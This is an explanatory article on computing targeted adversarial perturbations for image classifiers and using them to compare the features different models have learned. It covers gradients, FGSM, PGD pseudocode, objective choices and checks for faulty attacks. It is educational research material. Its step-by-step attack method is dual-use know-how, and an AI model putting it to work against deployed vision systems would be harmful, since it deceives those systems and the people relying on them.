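# Targeted adversarial perturbations and how to use them to compare what trained image models have learned

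## Image classifiers, pixel gradients and adversarial examples

A targeted adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a trained image classifier gives the altered image a particular wrong label, called the target label. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original, and it can be too faint for a person to notice.

Security researchers study targeted adversarial perturbations mainly as attacks, but the perturbations are also useful for examining models. The change that produces the target label depends on which patterns in the image the model responds to. If two models need visibly different changes to give the same image the same target label, they probably respond to different patterns. Following this reasoning requires some knowledge of how a classifier turns pixels into a label and how its output changes when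 the pixels change.

### How a classifier turns pixels into probabilities

A digital image is an array of numbers. In a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels, each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million numbers. Classifiers usually take smaller images and rescale the values, often to the range from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used research dataset with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger dataset of photographs with 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An image's numbers, written as one long list, form a vector $x$. A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ of the same length, and the altered image is $x + \delta$.

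The classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each label. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. *Image Classification* (2025), a set of slides from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, gives an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat logit is −96.8. A neural network passes the image through many layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them, and may have millions of weights, but it also returns one logit per label.

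Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit $z_c$ and divides by the total:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other labels, their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and almost zero. The probability the model gives a label is called the label's likelihood, and the logarithm of that probability is the log likelihood. Most software works with the negative log likelihood, $-\log p(c \mid x)$, which is 2.04 for "cat" and falls towards zero as the probability approaches one. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels has a negative log likelihood of about 2.3 for each.

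### Gradients for weights and gradients for pixels

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, here the negative log likelihood of the correct label. For each training image, the program computes the loss and its derivative with respect to every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many images. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives at once by applying the chain rule backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and reusing the results from layers closer to the output.

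The same calculation can continue past the first layer's weights to the image, where it gives the derivative of the loss, or of any logit, with respect to each pixel value. These derivatives form the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel value. In the four-pixel classifier, the derivatives of the cat logit are the cat weights, so raising the fourth pixel value by one adds 2.0 to the logit, and raising the second by one subtracts 0.5. In a deep network, the input gradient differs from image to image, and it predicts the output well only for small changes to the image.

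Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, explains an attack as training with the roles of the image and the weights exchanged. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using gradients from the same backward pass that training uses to change the weights while the images stay fixed. The general name for this is gradient ascent in image space. Some authors call it descent, because raising a label's log likelihood is the same as lowering its negative log likelihood.

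### From synthetic images to small changes in real ones

Early work of this kind aimed to show what a network had learned, not to fool it. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues picked a single unit inside a trained network and looked for the image that would activate it most. They started from random pixel values, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, took a step along it, and rescaled the image's pixel values to a typical overall magnitude. They repeated this until the activation stopped growing. For networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels square, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, but this was no longer true for patches 20 pixels square. They also used the procedure to compare two architectures, and concluded that the two had learned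 quite different features (patterns in the input that a model measures and uses).

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the target from an inner unit to a label. They took a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, began with a blank image and searched for the image $I$ with a high logit $S_c$ for the class $c$, subtracting a penalty for large pixel values:

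$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The resulting pictures showed recognisable parts of objects in the class, often repeated. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability, for a reason that also applies to adversarial perturbations. A label's probability can rise because its own logit rises or because other labels' logits fall, so an image that maximises the probability may do so by lowering the other logits. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less distinct.

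Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put a different problem to the same kind of network. They began with a real photograph that the network classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would give it a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

where $f$ returns the network's label and the altered pixel values must stay in the permitted range. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they used an approximate numerical optimiser. The changes it found were tiny. Photographs of quite different things all received the label "ostrich" while looking the same as before. Size alone could not account for this. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hard to read left about half of them correctly classified, whereas the much weaker computed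 changes defeated the network every time. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training images. Perturbations are therefore partly common property, a complication for anyone who wants to use them to tell models apart.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum of pixel values to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose each value moves by $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. With $n$ pixel values and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of values, even though no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. At the same average weight, the effect is 49 times larger for an ImageNet image than for a CIFAR-10 image. Random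 noise has no such effect, because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this to carry over, but theirs is one of several explanations. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, regard the origin of adversarial examples as still unexplained and propose a geometric answer. They sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, and found that these spread over roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, while natural images of a class occupy about 10 or 20. If the region for every label fills nearly the whole space, any photograph lies close to all of these regions. On either account, we should expect a small perturbation to exist for almost any target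 label on a standard model, so its existence tells us little about that particular model. Any information about the model has to come from the perturbation's pattern or from how large it must be.

### Targeted and untargeted perturbations

An untargeted perturbation succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. Salvatore and colleagues write the condition for an image $x$ with correct label $c^*$ as

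$$\arg\max_{c} \, p(c \mid x + \delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon$$

A targeted perturbation must meet a stricter condition, $\arg\max_c p(c \mid x+\delta) = t$, for one target label $t$ chosen in advance. With only two labels, the two conditions are the same. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed, measured by a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

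The effect of a given budget varies greatly between models. Inkawhich's tutorial uses a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.1 per cent accuracy. A single untargeted gradient step lowers that to 48.6 per cent with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 14.1 per cent with a budget of 0.3, at which the change to the image is easy to see. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined drops from 94.78 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images to zero under attack with a budget of 8/255.

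A standard model is one trained on ordinary images, as these two were. An adversarially trained model has learned from perturbed images that keep their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, giving equal weight in the loss to the clean and the perturbed form of each image, and the error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual formulation:

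$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the perturbation that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the perturbation back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each one. Their best CIFAR-10 network was 46 per cent accurate under their strongest attacks.

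Adversarially trained models have improved since, but they are still far from immune. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The strongest, Swin-L, classifies 79.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly and 62.3 per cent under attack with a budget of 4/255. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed.

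### Equal accuracy, different features

Test accuracy is the usual way to compare two classifiers, but it can hide large differences in how they work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on test images made the same way, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule a classifier uses. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned position, so it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

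Position is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example, a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict the label because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

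Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on images that differ systematically from the training data. This works well, but someone has to suspect a particular shortcut first and then find or make the images. Comparing perturbations takes less foresight. If a network classifies by position, one would expect the perturbation that changes its answer from "star" to "moon" to add brightness in the corners where moons used to appear. If it classifies by shape, the changes should gather around the outline of the star. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) proposed this approach for a bottle classifier that had learned to recognise the camera. They suggested attacking different models on the same image and comparing the perturbations.

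For a linear classifier with two labels, the most effective perturbation within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of each weight, so comparing two models' perturbations is exactly equivalent to comparing the signs of their weights. The perturbation can still be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues computed it for a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, but a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with either digit. In a deep network, the perturbation depends on the image, the budget and the optimiser as well as the weights, so it supports weaker inferences about the model.

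Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps alongside their synthetic class images. A saliency map uses the size of a single input gradient at each pixel to show which pixels a logit is most sensitive to. Unlike a saliency map, a perturbation produces an altered image that anyone can feed back into the model to check whether the label changes.

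## Computing a targeted perturbation step by step

The computation begins with the input gradient of the target label's log likelihood, which has a simple formula in a linear classifier.

### The gradient of the target's log likelihood

Let $w_k$ be the vector of the classifier's weights for label $k$ and $b_k$ its constant, so that the logit is $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives the log likelihood of the target label $t$:

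$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the first term is $w_t$. For the second term, the chain rule gives the sum of $e^{z_k} w_k$ over all labels, divided by the sum of the exponentials. Each exponential divided by that sum is the probability $p_k$, so

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = w_t - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

The gradient is the target's weights minus the mean of all the labels' weights, where each label counts in proportion to its current probability. If the model is almost certain of the original label $s$, the mean is close to $w_s$ and the gradient is close to $w_t - w_s$. A step along it brightens the pixels that count more towards the target than towards the original label, and darkens those that count more towards the original label. If a third label becomes more probable along the way, its weights count more in the mean, so the steps also start to move the image away from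 that label.

The target's own weights are part of the mean. Collecting them in one place gives an equivalent formula:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = (1-p_t)\Big(w_t - \sum_{k\neq t} \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\, w_k\Big)$$

The fractions add up to one, so the bracket is the target's weights minus a weighted average of the other classes' weights. The factor $1-p_t$ changes only the gradient's length. It is close to one when the target is unlikely and approaches zero as the target's probability approaches one.

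In a deep network, the chain rule replaces each weight vector with the gradient of the corresponding logit. Stacked in rows, these gradients form the Jacobian $J(x)$, and

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = J(x)^\top (e_t - p)$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_t$ has a one in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. For an ImageNet classifier the Jacobian has about 150 million entries, but a program never needs to write it out. Backpropagation starts from $e_t - p$ at the logits and carries that one vector back to the pixels. Because the Jacobian changes with the image, the program has to compute the gradient again after each step.

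### Which way to step

Many papers call the negative log likelihood the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is the log likelihood's gradient with the opposite sign, so a targeted attack steps against it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give both forms of the rule. With a step size $\alpha$ and only the sign of each entry in use, it reads

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_t(x_i)\big) = x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x [-\log p_t(x_i)]\big)$$

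An untargeted attack increases the negative log likelihood of the correct label, so adapting its code for a targeted attack requires replacing the correct label with the target and reversing the sign of the gradient step. Changing only the label makes the target less likely at every step.

Published descriptions sometimes have the sign wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe backpropagating the negative log likelihood of the target label and taking steps "in the direction of the resulting image gradient". Taken literally, those steps would move the image away from the target. Their perturbations did flip the label, so the mistake is probably only in the wording. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists seven functions for an attack to minimise. The first has the same sign error, as it is printed as minus the cross-entropy loss plus one.

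A simple test settles the matter for any program: take one very small step and check that the target's probability has risen.

### A four-pixel example

This example uses an image of four pixels, all with the value 0.5, and a linear classifier with two labels. Only the difference between the two weight vectors matters, and here it is $u = w_t - w_s = (3, -1, 2, -2)$. The target margin, meaning the target's logit minus the other label's, is $u \cdot x$ plus a constant. With a constant of −2.2, the margin is $1.0 - 2.2 = -1.2$, and the target's probability is $1/(1+e^{1.2})$, or 0.23.

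The gradient of the log likelihood is $(1 - 0.23)\,u$, about $(2.3, -0.8, 1.5, -1.5)$, and its signs are $(+, -, +, -)$. A sign step of 0.05 raises the first and third pixels by 0.05 and lowers the other two by the same amount. Together, the four changes increase the margin by $0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40$.

| Steps taken | Pixel values | Target margin | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
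| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The third step produces an exact tie, and the fourth changes the predicted label. With the sign reversed, the first step would have changed the margin to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17.

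A linear model doesn't need the iteration. The margin grows by the size of the change times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. That sum is 8 here, so a change of 1.2/8 = 0.15 in every pixel brings the margin to zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula that moves every pixel by twice this amount, 0.3 in this example, which changes the margin from −1.2 to +1.2.

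If we measure the perturbation by its L2 norm, the best direction is $u$ itself. The shortest perturbation that reaches the tie is $(0.20, -0.07, 0.13, -0.13)$. Its L2 norm is 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the sign version. It changes the first pixel three times as much as the second because the first matters three times as much, while the sign version changes both by the same amount.

The example shows on a small scale what Goodfellow and colleagues argued, that many tiny changes add up. Suppose the image had 4,000 pixel values instead of four, with the same four weight differences repeated a thousand times, and the margin were still −1.2. The magnitudes of the weight differences would sum to 8,000, so a change of 0.00015 per value, about a twenty-sixth of a grey level, would be enough. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the effect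 of random changes is typically smaller than that of targeted ones by the square root of the number of values, a factor of 388 for an ImageNet image.

The assumption that weights stay the same size as the image grows is usually wrong, according to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). Before training, programs set a network's weights at random, using smaller values when each unit has more inputs so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. With $d$ inputs, the typical weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the combined effect of the changes grows as $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$. The expected effect on an ImageNet image is therefore 7 times that on a CIFAR-10 image, instead of 49 times. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the rule for untrained networks of many designs. They then trained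 networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and the gradients still grew as $\sqrt{d}$. Strong adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension altogether. They point out that as an image gains pixels, the logit and the change in the logit grow by the same factor. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 and at 200 by 200 pixels. The perturbations needed for 99 per cent of the digits to be misclassified were equally visible at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

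The two results are compatible if the weights shrink at different rates as the number of pixels grows. If we copy each pixel in the four-pixel example a thousand times and divide each weight by a thousand, the classifier behaves as before. The magnitudes still sum to 8, and reaching a tie still requires a change of 0.15. A linear classifier that keeps its weights small can come close to this case, whereas deep networks trained in the ordinary way seem to keep weights that are large given how many there are. The effects of small pixel changes add up in both, but the number of pixels alone doesn't determine how small a perturbation can be.

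### From one step to many

With two labels and linear logits, the signs of the gradient never change, so one sign step of 0.2 ends at the same image as four steps of 0.05. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies a single step of this kind to any network. In its targeted form it computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big)$$

In a deep network, a single large step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues tested step sizes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the Inception v3 network. An untargeted single step of two grey levels halved the accuracy, but larger steps lowered it little further until they reached 32 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues then took repeated steps of one grey level towards the label with the lowest predicted probability for each image. The network misclassified most of the resulting images, even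 when the total perturbation was fairly small. The researchers chose such distant targets because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only changes the label to a similar one, such as from one breed of sled dog to another.

PGD is this iteration with an explicit projection and, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, a random start. A targeted version for either norm looks like this:

```
inputs: image x with values in [0, 1], target label t,
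        budget ε, step size α, number of steps N

δ ← 0                          (or a random point within the budget)
best ← none

repeat N times:
    g ← gradient of log p_t with respect to the pixels, at x + δ

    L-infinity:  δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
                 limit every entry of δ to the range −ε to ε
    L2:          δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
                 if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂

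    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

    if the model's label for x + δ is t, and log p_t is the
    highest so far among such images:  best ← δ

return best
```

Some evidence that the procedure finds the right perturbation comes from cases where theory gives the answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks with a middle layer narrower than the input. For such a network, the L2 perturbation that best raises one logit over another is the difference between the two labels' output weights, mapped back to the input through the first layer. PGD's perturbations were close to this one, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 in the smallest network and 0.92 in the largest, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

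### Choosing the step, the budget and the start

**Sign or L2 step.** The direction that achieves the largest gain for a given step size depends on the norm used to measure that size. If the budget limits each pixel value separately, every value should move by the full amount, which gives the sign step. If it limits the Euclidean (L2) length, the step should follow the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the step size meaningful, since raw input gradients can be tiny. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to search step sizes from 1 to over 30,000 for raw gradients.

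The sign step moves a pixel the model barely uses as far as one it relies on, which is a drawback for anyone inspecting the result. Yang and colleagues ran seven steps against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Sign steps changed 86.9 per cent of pixel values by the full budget. Raw gradient steps did so for 59.1 per cent and left many values almost unchanged, but the attack was slightly weaker. Yang and colleagues got a stronger attack than either by adding up raw gradient steps without a limit and applying the budget only to the copy that goes into the model. This method changed 70.6 per cent of values by the full budget.

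**Step size and number of steps.** The steps must add up to more than the budget, to allow for changes of direction. Kurakin and colleagues took ten steps of one grey level for a budget of eight. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and five restarts. If the steps are too large, the image jumps back and forth across the best point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify the fixed step size as one of the two main reasons PGD fails. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At intervals, it checks whether fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the objective or the best value has stalled. If so, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step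 versions on 32 of 43 models.

**Budget and projection.** In the four-pixel example with a budget of 0.1, the first two steps use up the budget, and the projection cancels every later step. The margin stays at −0.4 whatever the step size, because flipping the prediction requires a budget above 0.15. When several models are compared, the choice of budgets depends on the design of the comparison.

A search for the smallest perturbation does not need a budget. Carlini and Wagner minimise the perturbation's size plus a constant $c$ times a function that is zero or less when the model outputs the target. If $c$ is too small, the image does not change and the attack fails. If $c$ is too large, the first steps move the image towards the target label regardless of the perturbation's size. They therefore search for the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. In 70 per cent of their tests, the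 resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the best they could find, and in 98 per cent it was within 30 per cent.

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the result a valid image. Clipping only moves an altered value back towards the original, so it cannot make the change exceed the perturbation budget. A white pixel can't get any brighter, so white areas may show no change even where the gradient step would brighten them. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$ and optimise $v$, which can take any value. This suits optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping interferes with their updates.

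**Random start.** Starting from a random point within the budget can help an attack that gets stuck near the original image, and trying several starts gives it more chances to succeed. Different starts can also produce very different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget and almost at right angles to each other. Two perturbations can therefore look unrelated even though they come from the same model and image. A random start also leaves noise in pixels that don't affect the model's output, especially with L2 steps. Starting from zero avoids that noise and makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the perturbation could vary with the starting point.

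**When to stop.** Jackson and colleagues stopped once the model's prediction favoured the target. This keeps the perturbation small, but its final size depends on the step size. In the example, the attack stops at a perturbation of 0.20, although anything over 0.15 would be enough. Running all the steps shows how far the target's probability can rise within the budget. Carlini and Wagner offer an intermediate rule: continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by a chosen amount, $\kappa$.

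The perturbation depends partly on the attack method. In *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve attacked ResNet50 with gradient ascent, iterative sign steps, the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues, and the method of Carlini and Wagner, and each method produced a different perturbation pattern. For the difference between two models' perturbations to reflect only what the models have learned, both perturbations must be computed with the same method and settings.

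### Log likelihood, logit or margin

The attack can raise three different quantities, and their gradients differ in ways that affect both the success rate and the pattern.

| Quantity to raise | Input gradient |
|---|---|
| Log likelihood, $\log p_t$ | $(1-p_t)$ times [$\nabla z_t$ minus a weighted mean of the other labels' $\nabla z_k$] |
| Logit, $z_t$ | $\nabla z_t$ |
| Margin, $z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k$ | $\nabla z_t$ minus $\nabla z_k$ for the strongest rival $k$ |

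The gradient of the log likelihood shrinks as the attack succeeds. In the four-pixel example, the factor $1-p_t$ falls from 0.77 to 0.40 over the four steps, and it would be 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, say this is why extra iterations help little with the cross-entropy loss. They recommend the plain logit, whose gradient doesn't shrink this way, for perturbations meant to transfer to other models.

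Fading cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues used sign steps. The factor scales every entry of the gradient equally, so it cancels in a sign step and in a normalised L2 step. It does slow an attack that uses raw gradients, and it also causes rounding problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_t$ rounds to exactly one when the target's margin reaches about 17, and the target's own term drops out of the gradient. The logit's gradient also points in a different direction, because it doesn't include the other labels' terms, and that direction may matter more than its length.

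Fading also matters in Carlini and Wagner's method, where one constant has to balance the objective against the perturbation's size throughout the search. They compared seven objectives on handwritten digits with random target labels. The objective based on the margin between logits always succeeded and gave the smallest perturbations. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were 20 to 27 per cent longer. Objectives that used probabilities without a logarithm succeeded in only 44 to 74 per cent of cases. The target's logit rose almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the altered one, so a constant that suited the start of the search also suited the end. A probability instead follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends objectives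 built on logits for the same reason.

The plain logit has a more serious flaw when the purpose is to compare models. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity to all of them changes no probability. Suppose the weights in the four-pixel example are $(2, 0, 1, -1)$ for the target and $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ for the other label. A second model has $(3, -1, 2, -2)$ for the target and zeros for the other label. The differences are the same, so with equal constants the two models give identical probabilities for every image. But an attack on the target's logit doesn't change the second pixel in the first model and darkens it in the second. The perturbations would wrongly suggest that the models have learned different things. The log likelihood and the margin are safer choices because they depend only on differences between logits.

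The margin also has a weakness, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes its value without changing any label. Croce and Hein remove this dependence on scale by dividing the margin by the spread of the largest logits. Their targeted formula uses the first, third and fourth largest logits, so it works only for classifiers with at least four labels.

### Faults and how they show

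A faulty attack usually still returns a perturbation, which may look convincing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends basic checks. Many small steps should work at least as well as one large step, raising the limit on the perturbation's size should never lower the success rate, and a plot of the loss against the number of steps should show whether the attack is still making progress. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) adds a check that removes the size limit. The attack can then reach every image of the target class, so if it still fails, it must be stuck in a flat region of the loss or contain a mistake.

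If the target label appears during the attack but disappears when the altered image goes through the complete system, the gradient probably omits part of the preprocessing. Pintor and colleagues cite attacks on a model that compressed its input as a JPEG file, in which the attackers had removed the compression step. Resizing causes the same problem when the attack alters the small image that enters the network instead of the larger original photograph. To fix this, the function that the program differentiates should include every step between the pixels and the logits. If a step has no useful derivative, such as rounding, the program can apply it in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass.

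Normalisation causes a less obvious error. Many networks take pixel values that have had a mean subtracted and then been divided by a standard deviation, often around 0.2. If the attack works on these normalised values, a budget of 0.03 allows a change of only 0.006 in the real pixels, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 distorts the image. The same budget would then allow different pixel changes for two models with different normalisation.

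If two passes over the same image return different logits, the model may still be in training mode. In this mode, dropout switches off a random set of units on each pass, and batch normalisation rescales the activations using the other images in the batch. The gradient then depends partly on chance and partly on which images share the batch. In many libraries, each pass also updates the averages that batch normalisation stores, so the attack changes the model. Switching to evaluation mode prevents both problems and still allows gradients to be computed. For models that are random by design, Pintor and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over many passes. To detect the problem, they measure the loss at 100 points very close to the image and check whether it changes by 10 per cent or more on average.

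When gradients vanish, some gradient entries are exactly zero and the corresponding pixels never move. Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that the correct label's probability rounded to one. Almost every entry of the gradient was then zero, and untargeted PGD had almost no effect until they divided the logits by a constant. A targeted attack on the log likelihood is less likely to have this problem at the start, because the target's probability is then near zero and the factor $1-p_t$ is near one. If the gradient vanishes anyway, using the margin or rescaling the logits may restore it, but neither will help if a layer has no usable derivative.

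Attacks can also end too early or return the wrong image. Pintor and colleagues describe evaluations that misjudged models because the attacks ran for only seven or ten PGD steps. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1 per cent of the total fall in the loss. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when it missed the goal and an earlier one had reached it. The variable `best` in the pseudocode prevents this.

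Finally, the perturbation may be lost when the altered image is saved to a file. Saving rounds each value to a whole grey level, so changes smaller than half a level, or about 0.002, disappear. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each value by only 0.0013, so saving would erase it completely. The model then gives the target label to the image in memory but the original label to the reloaded file. JPEG compression alters the pixels further, so a lossless format such as PNG is better. Carlini and Wagner round the altered image to whole grey levels before counting it as a success. When rounding undoes the effect, they adjust single pixel values by whole levels until the target label returns, which always worked in their experiments. The perturbation to keep is the difference between the saved altered image and the saved original.

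## Making the comparison between models fair

Perturbations made for two models can differ because the models differ or only because the attacks did, so a fair comparison changes only the model. Repeated attacks on one model can also give different perturbations, so a fair comparison measures that variation too.

### What to hold fixed

Every model should receive the same image and the same target label. An untargeted attack can push each model toward a different wrong label, so the perturbations differ partly because the labels do. The labels can also differ if the target depends on each model's own ranking, as when an attack aims for the label the model ranks least likely. Drawing the targets at random before running any attack is safer.

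Some attacks will fail. When that happened in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) switched to another target, trying up to five times per image. This suited their aim of finding small perturbations that transfer. In a comparison, switching the target for only one model would leave the models with different targets for the same image, so the comparison should keep the original target and report the failure.

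The optimiser and the number of steps also change the perturbation. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares perturbations that were all computed on the Inception v3 network. Going from one plain sign step to ten made the perturbations gradually less effective on other networks, while a version with momentum stayed effective.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that papers often claim a new attack beats earlier ones while using different settings and different numbers of calls to the model. Their benchmark counts every forward and backward pass so that each attack gets the same amount of computation.

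However, using an equal number of steps does not guarantee that every attack has finished. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the number of steps an attack needs differs substantially between defended models. The best solution is to run every attack for as many steps as the slowest attack needs. That number is high enough if doubling it barely changes the results for any model.

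Finally, every model needs the same pixel scale. A small wrapper around each model can accept values from 0 to 1 and then apply that model's own normalisation.

### Images that every model classifies correctly

If one of two models already mislabels an image, the attack on that model has to move the image away from a different label, so the perturbation will look different even if both models respond to the target label in the same way. Most comparisons therefore use only images that every model classifies correctly.

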